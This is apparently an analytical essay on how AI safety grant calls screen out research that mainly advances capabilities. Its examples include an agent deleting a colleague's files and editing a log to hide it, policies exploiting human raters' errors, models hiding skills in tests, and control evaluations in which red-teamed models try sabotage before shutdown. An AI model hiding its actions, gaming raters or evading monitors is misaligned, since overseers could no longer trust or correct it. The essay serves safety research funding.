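The 2025 call has no general rule about spillover, but four of its rules remove many proposals that would mainly advance capability.

In its research area on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a goal that its developer tried to forbid. It excluded mere hallucinations and mistakes because it expected these to fade as models became more capable. For example, an agent freeing up disk space might delete the wrong folder because two names look alike. This would not qualify, because a more capable agent would probably avoid the error. It would qualify if the agent deleted a colleague's files and edited the log to hide what it did, since a more capable agent might just hide it better.

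The rule resembles choosing problems by how closely they correlate with general capabilities, but it requires no benchmark scores. It would exclude most rewards for factual accuracy and keep work on deception. It can also exclude useful safety work, such as training models to admit ignorance, which Kalai and colleagues expect even very capable models to need. Because the rule selects problems rather than methods, it would allow work on cheating in programming tasks, even though that work would probably improve capabilities too.

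For research on reward hacking of human oversight, Open Philanthropy required that the mistakes being exploited come from human raters. It was not interested in projects that only show that a policy can exploit a learned reward model. It preferred realistic experiments in which a policy learns to exploit raters' errors and produces very bad outputs that they still rate highly. It also wanted to know how such a policy behaves when it expects no reward.

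Much of the research on overoptimisation would fail this test because, like Gao and colleagues' experiments, it replaces human raters with a "gold" reward model. The rule excludes many projects whose results would help capability developers just as much. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment would qualify, because training the model made people accept more wrong answers. Companies have less reason to study errors that their customers also overlook. But Open Philanthropy also invited new methods for correcting human mistakes, and a method that helps people judge difficult answers may improve the policy's reasoning. Open Philanthropy requires these methods to work even when a policy optimises against them, which excludes weak judges but may still allow ones with high spillover.

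Open Philanthropy was especially interested in probes that track whether statements are true, because an accurate lie detector could reveal many other kinds of misbehaviour. It required researchers to compare their probes with the best simple alternative, which is the policy itself fine-tuned as a classifier when labels are plentiful, or a prompted model when they are scarce.

A probe can catch fewer lies than the baseline and still be useful. Suppose a prompted model catches 60 of 100 lies and a probe catches 55, including 20 that the prompted model missed. Together they catch 80. Each also adds false alarms, so a fair comparison would hold their number fixed. This comparison removes projects whose apparent safety gain is available with a simpler method. The area's focus on monitoring also limits how much its research directly improves capabilities.

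A control evaluation tests whether AI systems could sabotage their developers despite the safeguards. In the version Open Philanthropy describes, a blue team designs a system for getting useful work from AI models. A red team controls the untrusted models and tries to achieve a harmful side goal before the blue team shuts them down. The tasks have to resemble valuable real work, and the red team has to be strong.

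Open Philanthropy suggested testing debate and AI critics with a red team. Elasky and colleagues' experiment had no red team, so it would not qualify. Adding one would not reduce how much a better critic advances capabilities, but it would show whether the critic also makes the system safer against an opponent.

Some parts of the call could also advance capability. One of its favoured topics is using a model's internal states for practical tasks, including getting the model to show its full ability in tests. Open Philanthropy says strong versions of this could provide "capability augmentation" after training, for instance by removing parts of the model's parameters that only add noise. The work has a safety purpose, because a test for dangerous skills is unreliable if the model can hide them, but the same technique could improve a commercial product.

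Another suggested project is an evaluation that measures both competent misbehaviour and any loss of general capabilities. The evaluation would detect a safety tax, but an applicant could meet the request without reporting a capability gain.

### Coefficient Giving's later calls

The 2025 call closed to new applicants that April, with a grace period for late submissions. Coefficient Giving later hoped to update and reopen it, perhaps permanently, but said its three technical grantmakers were often short of time. According to *Coefficient Giving*, MATS's page for a fellowship with the team, it made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The fellows may help write future calls.

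Coefficient Giving's other calls cover different subjects. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a January 2026 deadline, and its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February. The organisation is winding down the fund behind the forecasting call. *Project Tailwind*, from September, seeks founders for ambitious AI safety initiatives. The 2025 rules may no longer apply to reward-model proposals.

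Coefficient Giving is also acting faster. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Speed helps if AI is advancing quickly. Twelve days is too short to commission a careful experiment on spillover, but a funder working at that pace could include one in the grant.

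### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute lists five criteria for first-stage applications to the Alignment Project. Reviewers assess whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. None of the criteria concerns spillover into capabilities.

The relevance criterion excludes some capability work, because the research must help reduce risks from misaligned systems. But two other criteria could favour a project with high spillover. Innovation means going beyond small improvements to existing methods, which favours the unusual research that Soares thinks could speed up AI the most. To show that a project is actionable, applicants should consider the needs of industry and regulators, so a general judge that companies want would do well.

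At the second stage, each organisation in the funding coalition may score applications by its own criteria, so one of them could consider spillover even though the guidance does not cover it.

The first round was larger than planned. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced 60 awards and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round that summer. But by August, AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

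### Leaving it to the grantmakers

Smaller funds often rely on individual judgement. In 2023, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, publicly discussed spillover from safety research into capability after a potential donor worried that AI safety was a front for capability research. One manager, speaking personally, would not promise that the fund did more good than harm, and said the most obvious way it could do harm was by advancing capability more than safety. The managers watched for this risk but differed on how much weight to give it, and they had not kept good records of harm from past grants.

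Another manager thought the risk of safety research advancing capabilities was fairly small. People in the same community had advanced capabilities, but nearly all of them had set out to do so. The manager guessed that research aimed directly at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that advances it by accident. The one exception was applied work on RLHF, the most relevant case for funders of reward model research.

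The same manager pointed out that rejecting an application can also increase capability. Some researchers who cannot get a safety grant take jobs at AI companies, including on capability teams. A reviewer should therefore consider both whether someone else would do the project and what the applicants would do without the money.

The fund may no longer be a dependable option. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes EA Funds, which appears to be the fund's parent organisation, as giving $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but also as in transition.

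The Survival and Flourishing Fund also leaves much to individual evaluators, who assess applications separately in a procedure called the S-process. Lightcone Commons, a 2026 grant platform whose creators worked with the same group, lets donors defer to evaluators with strong track records and share the cost of projects. Evaluators in systems like these can judge spillover differently, so donors who care about it would need to ask them how they judge it.

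Expert opinion does not yet give funders an obvious ranking to follow. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey in which most alignment researchers accepted work that might also advance capabilities, but a funder cannot tell from this whether a probe is a better investment than a rubric. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of 21 favoured areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew, so that list is not a neutral ranking either.

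### Where the money comes from

AI companies pay for some of this research. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that the company wants to support ideas from outside the leading laboratories. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project. All four would benefit commercially from better reward models and verifiers, so they have an interest in projects with high spillover. There is no evidence here that this interest affected the awards, but the coalition could reduce the concern by publishing how each member scored the winning projects.

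Thinking Machines Lab awards its grants as credits for Tinker, its own product for fine-tuning models. The company recently released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its grants focus on the safety of such models, so the research could help the company defend releasing them, and researchers who accept the credits learn to use its product. The grants can still benefit safety research, since the suggested topics include when reward hacking emerges, whether early signs predict it, and whether tricks for fooling a monitor transfer between tasks.

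The company also suggests an experiment that measures something close to differential safety progress. A team would fine-tune a model to improve its cyber defence skills, then measure how much the training helped defenders and attackers. If defensive skill rose by 12 points and offensive skill by 3, the gap would be 9. The company warns that the gap may disappear when attackers modify the model, or may exist only because the model hides its skills during tests. A reward-model project could use the same design, with honesty in place of defence and general ability in place of offence.

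Philanthropic funders may also have a financial interest in AI. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two companies' stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since gone public. He suspects that the wealth of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two major AI safety donors, depends heavily on the value of AI companies. Chen mainly worries that a crash would cut funding, but such investments also create a conflict of interest when a donor decides how much capability spillover to accept.

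### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers can ask about spillover even without a formal criterion for it. The questions below apply to any proposal for a reward model or verifier, but applicants can give a reassuring answer to each without good evidence.

| Question | How to satisfy it on paper only | More convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will the problem remain as models improve? | Cite a low correlation with capability from a few old models | Results from many current models, using a test chosen in advance |
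| Does the method beat ordinary training on safety? | Compare it with a poorly tuned baseline | An equal-compute baseline tuned by another team |
| How much does general ability rise? | Report no significant change on a short or nearly solved benchmark | The smallest gain the test could have detected |
| Would the method help a developer who had no interest in safety? | Try it briefly on code and report that it failed | A second team's attempt, with a bonus for success |
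| Does the scorer still work after a policy has trained against it? | Report its accuracy on a fixed test set | The policy's misbehaviour after training, as judged by people or an unrelated detector |
| Who tries to mislead the scorer? | Tell a model to lie in an obvious way | An independent red team that can train the policy |
| Who would do the work without this grant? | Assert that companies are not interested | Outside estimates for the safety gain and the capability gain separately |
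| What result would count against the method? | Promise to discuss limitations | A threshold, set in advance, for changing or stopping the project |

Applicants can also change how a project sounds without changing the work. Suppose a team wants $400,000 to train a better judge of mathematical proofs. The team could promise higher accuracy in one draft of its proposal and supervision of reasoning that people cannot check in another. If both drafts budget $380,000 for training the judge and $20,000 for testing whether a deceptive policy can fool it, they describe the same project. Funders can therefore learn more about the project's priorities from the budget than from the introduction.

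First-stage applications make this problem worse because they leave little room for evidence. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words. The UK AI Security Institute allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers could use this stage to reject clearly unsuitable projects and save detailed questions for the full proposal. Shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor, who could have suggested an equal-compute baseline or a stronger red team.

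Funders can also check answers after making a grant. The UK AI Security Institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once teams report progress against milestones. Schmidt Sciences funds large projects one year at a time and considers progress before renewing, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Either funder could make a spillover test an early milestone. Payment should depend on running the test properly and reporting the result, whatever it is, because a team paid only when it finds no capability gain has a reason to choose a test that cannot find one.
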